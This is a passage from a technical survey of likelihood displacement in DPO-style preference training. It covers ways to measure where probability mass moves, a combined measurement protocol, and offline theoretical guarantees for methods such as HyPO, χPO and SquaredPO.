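Pushing the rejected response towards zero then stops lowering the loss much, because the mixture can't fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$. If the loss on a pair ends no higher than it began, the chosen response must keep at least $1-\lambda$ of its original probability. With the paper's preferred $\lambda = 0.5$, its log-probability can fall by at most 0.69 nats, so the loss largely guarantees the flat curve. The loss does little to limit $y_3$, though. A policy very close to (0.2, 0, 0.8) can still have a lower Bounded-DPO loss than a reference of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

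Another result in the paper shows that a high total does not mean training went well. Adding a supervised term to DPO pushed the chosen responses towards 100% probability, but the model's average KL divergence from the reference was 347, compared with 372 for DPO alone and 177 for Bounded-DPO. The model with the supervised term had memorised its training answers, and the paper describes its reply to a simple equation as overfitted.

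These runs also used an extreme learning rate, 50 to 100 times that of the paper's main experiments. In the main experiments, DPO raised the small model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 23.0 after SFT to 25.3, and Bounded-DPO reached 27.2. The paper tracked the pair's total only in the extreme runs, so its results don't show whether the total fell in the runs where DPO helped.

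### The average log-ratio of chosen responses

The most common measurement is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over chosen responses. It has a precise meaning if we treat the chosen responses as samples from some distribution $p$. Adding and subtracting $\log p$ inside the average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[p \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big] - \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[p \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big]$$

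The average is therefore negative when the trained model fits the chosen responses worse than the reference policy did. If the reference policy matches the chosen data exactly, so that $p = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, the first term on the right is zero, leaving $-\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta]$. This is the negative forward KL divergence, as in the identity from *From r to Q*. Rafailov and colleagues rely on it in their paper on over-optimisation, on the grounds that SFT usually comes first.

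SFT meets the condition only roughly. If the reference policy falls short of a perfect fit by 0.1 nats per token, the first term is 20 nats over a 200-token response, and the average log-ratio would fall to −20 nats only if the second term reached 40. A small fall in the average is therefore a poor estimate of the forward KL divergence, though a large one is more reliable.

The divergence measures how far the model moved, but not where the probability went. Suppose a model answers the question about Canberra with "Yes, it is." 60% of the time, "Yes, Canberra is the capital" 20% of the time and "No, it's Sydney" 20% of the time. If "Yes, it is." loses 20 percentage points, the forward KL divergence is 0.105 nats whether those points go to the other correct answer or to the wrong one.

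The forward KL divergence can also miss a severe failure. Suppose 30% of the model's outputs turn into gibberish to which the reference policy assigns a probability of one in a billion, and the other outputs keep their proportions. The forward divergence is only $-\log 0.7 \approx 0.36$ nats, because it averages over what the reference policy writes. The reverse divergence, which averages over the trained model's own outputs, is about 5.6 nats. By contrast, an average drop in log-probability of 0.3 nats per token over a 200-token response would raise the forward divergence by 60 nats, even if it came from a harmless change of phrasing.

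Still, Rafailov and colleagues used the forward divergence to find out whether a fall in chosen log-probabilities is always a bad sign. They trained the three Pythia summarisers from their length analysis with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of $\beta$ for each. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset. They plotted each model's win rate against the square root of the forward divergence, estimated from the chosen responses in held-out data.

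As the chosen responses became less probable, the win rate first rose and then fell. Plots of win rate against the reverse divergence have much the same shape. In runs with a loose KL constraint, the win rate often peaked after a quarter of the data. The smallest model's win rate started to fall almost at once, while the largest model's showed little or no decline under IPO.

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that falling likelihoods need not be a problem and are even necessary for improvement. The necessity is partly arithmetic. If the reference policy matches the chosen data, any change to the model makes the average log-ratio negative, so a model that improves must show a fall. On the rising side of the hump, models improved even as likelihoods fell, which is strong evidence that displacement isn't harmful in itself. It doesn't show that the fall caused the improvement, and the declining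 side doesn't show what the worse summaries were like.

Other statistics from the preference pairs predicted quality no better. Within each model size, the win rate had no clear relation to how often the implicit reward ranked held-out pairs correctly, and the training loss was not a good predictor either.

An average can also hide large losses in some chosen responses behind gains in others. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* therefore plots the log-ratio of every chosen response separately. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Reddit summaries, 99.99% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass of DPO lost more in the second. Under the paper's alternative loss, only 10.91% did. Displacement in the DPO run was evidently a steady drift, not noise that later training corrected. But a histogram of chosen responses cannot show where the lost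 probability goes either.

There is a reason why scoring reference-like text is so uninformative about the destination. The average *log*-ratio over the reference policy's outputs falls as the model moves, but the average ratio does not:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 1$$

If 99.9% of what the reference policy writes has lost 60 nats of log-probability, those outputs now hold at most $e^{-60}$ of the trained model's mass, and practically everything the model writes comes from the remaining 0.1%. The outputs in that 0.1% need not be strange, since slightly rephrasing every sentence is enough to produce such a shift in long text. But a researcher who only scores samples from the reference policy will almost never see them.

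### Fixed probe sets

Researchers can also measure the probability of probes, which are texts from outside the training pairs, such as paraphrases, unrelated sentences or scrambled words. For each of 64 prompts, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o write a chosen, a rejected and an independent response, then made a close variant of the chosen response by hand.

On this set, they found that a chosen response gains probability after a step on its own pair, but many chosen responses lose probability after one joint step on all the pairs. Each single-pair step started from the same parameters.

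To first order, the joint step changes a response's log-probability by the sum of the changes the 64 separate steps would make. If a pair's own step raises the log-probability of its chosen response but the joint step lowers it, the other 63 pairs must have caused the drop. Kim and colleagues call this semantic spillover and attribute it to similarities in meaning.

They did not test that attribution directly. One could test it by scoring each chosen response after each of the 64 separate steps, which gives a 64-by-64 table, and checking whether the harmful pairs are the ones closest in meaning. The pairs may instead interfere because GPT-4o wrote all of them in the same style. The joint step, as written in the paper, also sums the gradients without dividing by 64, so it could be far longer than any single step, and the first-order argument may not hold exactly.

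Mouiche and Bahi use a similar set over a full training run. Probes like these can show which kinds of text move together, and they work even for text so unlikely that no sample would contain it. They cannot show how much mass moved. A paraphrase that rises from −150 to −130 nats becomes half a billion times as probable but will still never appear in a sample. A researcher also has to think of the right text beforehand, and nobody would have thought to include "textt", the token that came to dominate one of the collapsed models Li and colleagues studied.

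### Looking back from the final answers

One way around this is to take the probes from the trained model. Ren and Sutherland's top-token measurement does this one position at a time, along a fixed text. Wang, Wang and colleagues use whole answers in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025, revised 2026). They record the answer the final model gives to each held-out prompt when it always picks the most likely token, and call these answers endpoints. They then go back to earlier checkpoints to find which part of the loss was pushing the model towards them.

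Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ be the average negative log-probability of the endpoints. A small gradient step on a loss $\mathcal{L}$ lowers it in proportion to

$$\delta = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

A positive $\delta$ means that the step makes the final answers more likely. The DPO gradient is the sum of a term that raises the probability of chosen responses and a term that lowers the probability of rejected ones, so one can calculate $\delta$ separately for each term. Ordinary before-and-after scoring measures only their combined effect.

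Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the push on chosen responses accounted for most of the movement, and the push against rejected responses had no clear direction. The paper also tested prompts from HH-RLHF, which it calls out-of-distribution because they come from a different dataset, not because the responses are improbable. On these prompts, the push on chosen responses at first moved the model towards its final answers and the push against rejected responses moved it away, but later both directions reversed. In Qwen3, the reversal came between steps 120 and 150, whether the researchers sampled the endpoints or took the most likely tokens.

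This complicates the account based on the squeezing effect. If probability mass moved to the outputs that end up most probable because of the push against rejected responses, that push should point towards those outputs from the start. It pointed towards them in a separate experiment with a loss that only pushes responses down. In DPO, which also pushes preferred responses up, the downward push pointed towards them only late in training and only on prompts from another dataset.

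The full DPO loss had a positive score at every checkpoint. Wang and colleagues read this as a sign of a stable target, but the score was almost bound to be mostly positive. The effects of all the steps must add up to the total gain between the endpoints, and a model's own final answers are nearly always more probable at the end of training than at the beginning. The split between the two halves of the loss is therefore more informative. The score also assumes plain gradient steps, whereas the training used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step.

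Neither $\delta$ nor the endpoints measure quality. To test whether either half of the loss did harm when it pushed the model away from the endpoints, the researchers removed the rejected half early in training or the chosen half late. Both changes lowered the model's win rate against its SFT version, so a push away from the endpoints can still help, perhaps by restraining the other half. The researchers did not correct these win rates for length, which matters because DPO easily lengthens outputs.

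Endpoint probing can identify which part of the loss favoured a given answer and when. It doesn't measure how much mass the answer gained, and one answer per prompt is a small sample of what a model writes.

### Sampling and sorting

Measuring the mass of a type of response, such as refusals, requires sampling from the model before and after training and classifying the outputs. The refusal rates on SORRY-Bench and the counts of degenerate text come from this method.

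Its main weakness is rare outputs. If a type holds a share $q$ of the mass, the chance that $n$ independent samples contain none of it is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still compatible, at the 95% level, with never having seen the type:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Samples, none of the type | Largest share still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
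| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |

A type of reply that never appears in 1,000 samples may still hold about 0.3% of the probability mass, or 3,000 replies in a million. Small changes are also hard to detect. If a type appears 3 times in 1,000 samples before training and 10 times in 1,000 after, a difference at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

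The bound also depends on how the samples are spread over prompts. A thousand samples, taken as five for each of 200 prompts, limit the average share over those prompts to 0.3%, but the share on any single prompt could be as high as 45%. If a failure is certain on some prompts and impossible on others, five samples per prompt give no more information than one, and the bound for new prompts is 1.5%.

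Sampling settings can hide a type of answer. Many evaluations use top-p sampling at 0.95, which samples each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. If a type of answer has to begin with a token outside that set, it will never appear, however many samples are taken. These samples can be used to predict what users will see at the same setting, but not to trace where the probability went.

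Classifiers add their own errors. If a judge model mistakes 2% of refusals for compliance, a true compliance rate of 0.3% will look like more than 2%. The error cancels in a before-and-after comparison only if the judge's error rate stays the same. DPO changes the style of a model's answers, so it may well change that rate.

The summary statistic can also hide evidence of the movement. To evaluate their DPO models, Kim and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model and kept the highest score. By this measure, a model trained for two rounds on improved data beat ordinary DPO on 58.6% of prompts. But if 30% of a model's answers became terrible, all eight would be terrible on only about one prompt in 15,000, so the highest score would hardly change. The two-round model scored 68.6% on IFEval, compared with 76.2% for ordinary DPO.

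Several papers from 2026 sort or compare sampled outputs in more revealing ways. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) asks models for stories that begin "Once upon a time" and labels each story by attributes such as location. Adding up the probability of all stories with the same label gives the group totals needed to track where the mass goes. The paper then reduces these totals to an entropy, which is high when the labels vary a lot. Instruction-tuned models had much lower entropy than their base models, and larger instruction-tuned models generally had lower entropy than smaller ones. But entropy does not show which labels gained probability. A model that sets 70% of its stories in a forest and 30% in a castle has the same entropy as one that does the reverse.

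That comparison also covers every other training stage between the base model and the finished one. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) samples after each stage on 15 tasks, for a "Think" and an "Instruct" version of a model. SFT had already removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the Think version but only 38% in the Instruct version, and DPO then removed more from the Instruct version. How much DPO concentrates the mass evidently depends on how much diversity the earlier stages left. On a few mathematics and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased diversity. The lost diversity was in meaning, while the variety of wording held steady or grew, so a count of distinct phrases would have missed the loss.

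*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) adds a landmark. It samples answers to questions from Reddit and StackExchange, turns them and the human answers into vectors that represent their content, and compares the two sets by energy distance. In its standard form, with $h$ and $h'$ drawn from the human answers and $m$ and $m'$ from the model's, this is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|h-m\| - \mathbb{E}\|h-h'\| - \mathbb{E}\|m-m'\|$$

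DPO moved the sampled answers away from the human ones. In two sets of results for models that had first gone through SFT on human answers, the distance grew by 0.051 and 0.097, with intervals well above zero. Part of this increase could come from a loss of diversity like the one in the Instruct version. If a model's answers become more alike, the last term of the formula, $\mathbb{E}\|m-m'\|$, shrinks and the distance grows, even if the typical answer is no further from what people write.

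Another approach is to restrict the possible answers so that all of them can be counted. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) has a model pick its favourite animal from five lettered options, in 50 variations of the question, and compares the choices before training, after SFT and after DPO. With this format, one can read the probability of each letter from the model without sampling. However, a model's choice from a list may not match what it writes in response to an open-ended question.

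### A combined protocol

No published study seems to combine these measurements into one account of where the mass goes. The following protocol combines them, and its sample sizes are judgement calls.

1. Before training, choose 500 held-out prompts, including some from a different dataset, and define the response types. A reasonable list is: same meaning as the chosen response, same meaning as the rejected one, opposite meaning, worse than the rejected one, degenerate, and other. Allow "other" to split later, since it will contain the surprises.
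2. Draw 20 responses per prompt from the reference policy and 20 from the trained model, at temperature 1 and without top-p. That makes 10,000 per model, enough to bound the average share of an unseen type at about 0.03%. Repeat at the settings that users will get.
3. Have a classifier label the responses without knowing which model wrote them, and check at least 100 labels per type by hand for each model. Report every type's share before and after, with intervals from resampling whole prompts.
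4. Score all the sampled responses under both models. The reference policy's samples give the forward KL divergence and the trained model's samples give the reverse. For each type that gained, compare its per-token log-probability under the reference policy with that of the reference policy's own samples. A type that scores about as well was ordinary all along, while one that scores far worse is out-of-distribution.
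5. During training, log the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, the top-token probability and a small probe set at every checkpoint. These are cheap alarms. When one of them changes direction, sample from that checkpoint, because displacement can be harmful halfway through a run and benign by the end.
6. Take examples of each type that gained and use them as endpoints at the saved checkpoints, to find which half of the loss favoured them and when.
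7. Repeat the run with at least three random seeds, and once more with the labels in each pair assigned by coin toss. If a type gains just as much with random labels, the preferences did not put it there.

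## What the movement does to guarantees for offline training

Measurements show where probability mass went in one training run. A theoretical guarantee would limit in advance how much harm the movement can do. Such results usually concern offline training, where the developer has a fixed set of $n$ comparisons and collects no more. Many of them judge a policy by its regularised value $J(\pi)$, which is the RLHF objective computed with $r^*$, the true reward behind the annotators' choices. If $\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest value and $\hat\pi$ is the trained one, a guarantee takes the form

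$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{with probability at least } 1-\delta$$

The probability is over the random draw of the dataset. The shortfall $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $n$ grows, at a rate that depends on coverage.

### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, assume that the reference policy wrote the responses that annotators compared. Global coverage then means that a single constant limits how far any policy can exceed the reference:

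$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}} \quad \text{for every policy, prompt and response}$$

A policy could produce any one response every time, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is one over the reference probability of the least likely response. For the three answers with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, it is 5. A single response with a log-probability of −150 raises it to $e^{150}$. If some response has a reference probability of zero, no constant is large enough.

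Local coverage requires the same inequality, with a constant $C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}}$, but only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}$. A moderate KL limit still allows very large ratios. A policy that puts 10% of its mass on the reply at −150 nats, and otherwise copies the reference, has a divergence of only about 14.7 nats, but its ratio at that reply is $0.1\,e^{150}$, a tenth of the global constant. Song and colleagues note that the ratio can grow exponentially with the divergence, and therefore assume that $C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}}$ is reasonably small.

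### An accurate policy with an unboundedly bad value

Their Proposition 4.1 concerns a DPO policy that has learned the reward almost perfectly on the data distribution. The mean squared gap between its implicit reward and $r^*$, over responses from the reference policy, is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}$. This assumption is generous because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, and here the policy also has the correct additive constant.

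The construction has three answers with reference probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0), $\beta = 0.1$, and a true reward for $y_1$ that is 0.23 higher than for $y_2$.

1. The best policy is (0.909, 0.091, 0), which makes $y_1$ ten times as probable as $y_2$.
2. Lower the implicit rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ by 0.1 each. Dividing by $\beta$ turns this into a fall of 1 nat, so both probabilities shrink by a factor of $e$.
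3. The new policy is (0.334, 0.033, 0.632), because the freed mass has to go to $y_3$.
4. The mean squared error is only 0.01, and the ratio of $y_1$ to $y_2$ is still ten, so the DPO loss is the same as for the best policy.
5. The reference policy never writes $y_3$, so the KL divergence is infinite and $J = -\infty$.

The example by Xu and colleagues, which also used a probability of zero, needed annotators who never disagree. Song and colleagues show the same failure with noisy annotators and a bounded true reward.

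For IPO they assume even more: that the policy exactly minimises the loss on unlimited data from the reference policy. With reference probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) again, minimising the loss determines only the log-ratio of $y_1$ to $y_2$. The paper gives this as $p/\beta$, where $p$ is the probability that annotators prefer $y_1$. It should be $(p - \tfrac12)/\beta$, since two equally good answers should end up equally probable, but the argument still holds with this correction. If $p = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $y_1$ must be 7.4 times as probable as $y_2$, and (0.074, 0.010, 0.916) meets that condition as well as any other policy with the same ratio. That policy's value is again $-\infty$.

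An ordinary language model gives every string some probability, so the KL divergence can't be infinite. Another result in the paper doesn't require any response to have zero probability under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy writes some response $\tilde y$ once in 10,000 times, and the implicit reward is 10 too high there and exact everywhere else. The mean squared error is again 0.01. If the true rewards are all equal and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy writes $\tilde y$ practically every time. The KL penalty is $0.1 \times \log 10{,}000 \approx 0.92$, which is bad but finite. If the policy instead always wrote a reply with a log probability of −150 nats under the reference policy, the penalty would be 15.

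Global coverage is also sufficient. Song and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{dpo}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}}\big)$$

The proof uses the fact that any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. The trained policy's shortfall therefore cannot exceed the errors in its implicit reward, averaged over responses sampled from $\pi^*$ and from the trained policy. The data limits only the average error on responses sampled from the reference policy, and $C_{\text{glo}}$ is used to bound the other average from this one. In the example with $\tilde y$, the constant is at least 10,000, so the bound is around 1,000, which is too large to rule out any shortfall.

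### Why RLHF needs only local coverage

RLHF, unlike DPO, applies the KL penalty to the trained model's own samples, so any mass that moves to $y_3$ costs something.

Song and colleagues turn this into a bound by assuming that the learned reward always lies between $-R'$ and $R'$. The reference policy pays no penalty, and no policy can beat its average reward by more than $2R'$. The RLHF optimum therefore cannot pay a penalty above $2R'$, which means

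$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{rlhf}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big] \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

Local coverage within that radius is then enough, and the shortfall is $O(C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}})$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}$ is the learned reward's mean squared error on the data distribution.

Much of the contrast between RLHF and DPO comes from the bound on the reward. The paper acknowledges that RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model gave $y_3$ an infinite score. It defends the bound by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit. But if the implicit rewards did stay within $\pm R'$ at every response, neither DPO nor RLHF could raise a response's probability above its probability under the reference model by more than a factor of $e^{2R'/\beta}$.

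That limit is also very loose. The theorem separates a finite worst case from an infinite one, but the finite one can still be very bad. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is $e^{20}$, or about 490 million. If a reward model overrates the earlier response, which the reference policy writes once in 10,000 times, by 1, the exact RLHF optimum multiplies its odds by $e^{10}$ and so writes it 69% of the time.

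The paper's remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), adds the missing KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates it on unlabelled samples from the model during training. If the KL divergence stays below $2R'/\beta$, HyPO gets the same guarantee as RLHF. In practice $R'$ is unknown, so the authors tuned the weight of the penalty instead. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO cut the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. On chat data, DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. The HyPO run on chat data also included a length penalty, so the KL term may not explain the whole difference. That run took 18 hours, compared with three for DPO.

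### Good responses that the data leaves out

An unseen response can be a threat, but it may also be the best answer available. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove that if the process that generates the pairs never produces a given high-reward response, a step of gradient descent on the DPO loss leaves that response's probability unchanged. DPO therefore has no direct way to raise that probability, however well training goes.

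The proof treats each response's log-ratio as a separate quantity that training can adjust freely. But normalisation alone can change the probability of an unseen response, as it did in the three-answer example with separate logits. The theorem is better read as describing the direct push on a response, which is zero for unseen responses.

Because parameters are shared, training on some responses can change the probability of others, and this works well in an example from Song and colleagues. Three answers start out equally likely, with feature vectors (1, 0) for $y_1$, (½, ½) for $y_2$ and (0, 1) for $y_3$. The true reward is linear in the features and equals 1, 5.5 and 10, respectively. (The printed reward vector has the order reversed, which must be a slip, since the stated conclusion requires $y_3$ to be best.) Comparisons of $y_1$ with $y_2$ alone are enough to learn that the second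 feature is worth more than the first. With $\beta = 10$, the resulting policy is (0.20, 0.31, 0.49). Both responses in the data lose probability, while $y_3$, the best response, gains it even though no annotator saw it.

Likelihood displacement is desirable here only because the reward is linear in those features. If the true reward of $y_3$ were −10, the comparisons and the trained policy would be the same.

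A simulation in the paper supports this. It used 100 responses with 16 shared features, and comparisons among only the first 50. The chosen responses lost probability, and the best response, which was unseen, gained. In a second version with 500 responses and no shared features, the average probability of the uncovered half rose regardless of quality. This is puzzling because, with separate logits, a uniform start and plain gradient descent, each step raises one logit by as much as it lowers another, so the covered half can't lose mass overall. Some other detail of the setup, such as the parametrisation or the optimiser, must account for the rise.

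Pan and colleagues also derive the policy to which DPO converges. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

A response gains on others the more often it appears as chosen rather than rejected, and a small $\beta$ exaggerates the difference. The formula does not require the Bradley–Terry model, but it does require the chosen and rejected responses to be independent draws, which they aren't when an annotator sorts a pair. If every pair contains $y_1$ and $y_2$, and annotators pick $y_1$ 80% of the time, DPO with $\beta = 1$ should multiply the odds of $y_1$ by 4, but the formula gives 16. For an unseen response, the fraction is zero over zero, so the formula does not determine where displaced mass goes.

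Their experiments suggest that including good responses helps. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and UltraFeedback prompts, they kept the worst available response as the rejected one and improved the chosen one in steps. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they always used the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, the score stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. They didn't track any unseen responses, so the results are consistent with the theorem but don't test it.

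### Pessimism over plausible reward models

One way to restore a guarantee is to assume the worst about whatever the data leaves open. Fisch and colleagues take a set $\mathcal{S}$ of reward models that all fit the comparisons reasonably well, and look for the policy that maximises

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{S}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

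Moving mass to $y_3$ helps only if it increases expected reward under every plausible reward model. The paper's Theorem 2 gives a simpler rule, that the pessimistic choice among the reward models' optimal policies is the one with the smallest forward KL divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi]$.

The rule resolves the ambiguity between policies A and B from the three-answer example, because the forward divergence is 0.47 nats for A and 2.27 for B. Along the line of equivalent policies, the divergence is smallest at (0.727, 0.073, 0.2), where $y_3$ keeps its original 20%. In general, for fixed ratios among the responses in the data, the forward divergence is smallest when the unseen responses keep their original total mass, divided among them as in the reference policy.

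As printed, the theorem needs another condition. It holds if $\mathcal{S}$ is convex, meaning that $\mathcal{S}$ contains every weighted average of its members, but it can fail otherwise. For example, suppose $\mathcal{S}$ contains just two reward models, one favouring $y_1$ and the other favouring $y_2$ equally strongly. The pessimistic choice is then to stay at the reference policy, which is optimal for neither model.

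A practical version adds $\gamma\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi]$ to the DPO loss, which amounts to supervised training on samples from the reference policy. This term becomes infinite if the probability of any response falls to zero, so it stops the margin from growing without bound. Fisch and colleagues prove that the resulting objective is equivalent to pessimism over all reward models whose DPO loss is close to the minimum, but they do not bound how many comparisons it takes to get a good policy. In their summarization experiments, the pessimistic methods beat DPO when the labels had a built-in bias toward longer or shorter summaries, and did about as well when the labels had no such bias.

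Convexity also matters for sample size. Several papers prove guarantees for DPO with a supervised term by assuming that the set of policies is convex, which is not true of neural networks. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that without convexity, the combined loss fails to achieve the kind of guarantee they seek.

### A penalty that grows with the ratio

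The guarantee they want depends on the coverage of a single policy,

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy, 1.7 for policy A and 4.5 for policy B. Guarantees for DPO depend on the largest coefficient among all policies that training could produce, even if the best policy is well covered. Under a guarantee that involves only $C^{\pi^*}$, the trained model does about as well as any policy the data covers, including the reference policy.

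Huang and colleagues trace the trouble to the logarithm in the KL divergence, which lets a policy raise a rare response enormously at little cost. They add the chi-squared divergence, $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1)^2]$, which grows with the square of the ratio. Working through the same derivation as for DPO gives the same loss with one change. Wherever DPO has $\log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of trained to reference probability, their method, χPO, has

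$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

The table shows how often the optimal policy writes the earlier response, which the reference policy writes once in 10,000 times, when a reward model overrates it. All other rewards are equal, and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Reward too high by | KL penalty | KL and chi-squared penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 69% | 0.09% |
| 2 | 99.998% | 0.18% |

With the KL penalty alone, the odds grow exponentially in the error, while with both penalties the probability grows roughly in proportion to it. The drawback of using both is that a rare response whose reward really is higher by 2 would also stay rare. A smaller $\beta$ lets good responses rise further, but also lets errors do more damage.

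For χPO, Theorem 3.1 states that with high probability

$$J_0(\pi^*) - J_0(\hat\pi) \lesssim V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $J_0$ is the expected reward without any penalty, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration and the sign $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The theorem assumes that:

- the reference policy wrote both responses in each pair, and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and $R$;
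- the set of policies contains the optimal one for the new objective;
- implicit rewards differ by at most $V$ between any two responses, including unseen ones;
- the developer tunes $\beta$ to the coverage of $\pi^*$, which is normally unknown.

χPO's guarantee depends heavily on an assumed bound on implicit rewards. χPO still computes its loss only on the pairs, so policies like B, with most of their mass on $y_3$, can reach a low loss. But if the implicit rewards differ by at most $V$, no ratio can exceed $1 + V/\beta$. With $V = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this limit is 21, while the same assumption in DPO allows ratios up to $e^{20}$. The χPO loss clips the reward difference on the training pairs, but this does not enforce the bound on responses outside the data.

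Huang and colleagues prove that without an assumption like Bradley–Terry, under which preferences come from a reward function, no method can achieve a guarantee based on the coverage of a single policy.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) removes the need to know the coverage of $\pi^*$ in advance. Its method, PEPO, relies on a pessimistic estimate of the policy's reward advantage over the data, which with high probability does not exceed the true value. However, one of its bounds grows with the number of possible responses, which is extremely large for text.

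### Which divergences resist displacement

Chi-squared is an f-divergence, which has the form $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$. Setting $f(t) = t\log t$ gives KL. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* gives two conditions for replacing $t\log t$ with another function.

The derivation of the loss requires the slope $f'(t)$ to go to $-\infty$ as $t$ approaches zero (assuming the slope has a limit there). The optimal policy then gives every response nonzero probability, so we can write reward differences in terms of the policy. Earlier work also required $f$ to be convex, but the paper proves that this is unnecessary.

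To resist displacement, the penalty function $f$ must have its minimum at $t = 1$ or above, where $t$ is the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. DPO is usually derived from a penalty on all responses, but a penalty on only the responses in the data gives exactly the same loss. For KL, the function $t\log t$ is lowest at $t = 1/e \approx 0.37$. The ratios cannot all fall to 0.37 when the penalty covers every response, because the probabilities must sum to one. But when it covers only the pair in the data, both of their ratios can fall that far, and the rest of the mass can move to unseen responses without penalty.

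The paper proves that if some unseen response has at least as high a reward as every response in the data, then at the optimum of this restricted objective, each response in the data has at most 37% of its reference probability. The bound is 57% for χPO and 100% for the paper's own choice, $f(t) = \tfrac12(\log t)^2$, so for that choice the result no longer implies a decrease. The condition is necessary but has not been shown to be sufficient. The argument also concerns the optima of an objective that shares DPO's loss, and does not show that training reaches them.

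The resulting loss, SquaredPO, replaces $\log z$ with $(\log z)/z$. In the paper's experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on Reddit summaries with each of the three losses, and GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with the original model's.

| Passes over the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

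DPO deteriorates with repeated training and the other two deteriorate far less, as the theory would suggest. But all three used $\beta = 0.01$, which regularizes DPO very weakly. With SquaredPO, a rejected response that falls by 5 nats already has an implicit reward of −7.4, and pushing it down further barely reduces the loss. DPO would have to push the response down by 742 nats to reach the same implicit reward. SquaredPO may therefore be stable largely because it stops changing the model early, and a win rate that stays within a point of 50% suggests that the model changed little. A comparison with DPO at a larger $\beta$ would help to separate this explanation from the theoretical one.

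### New comparisons from the trained model

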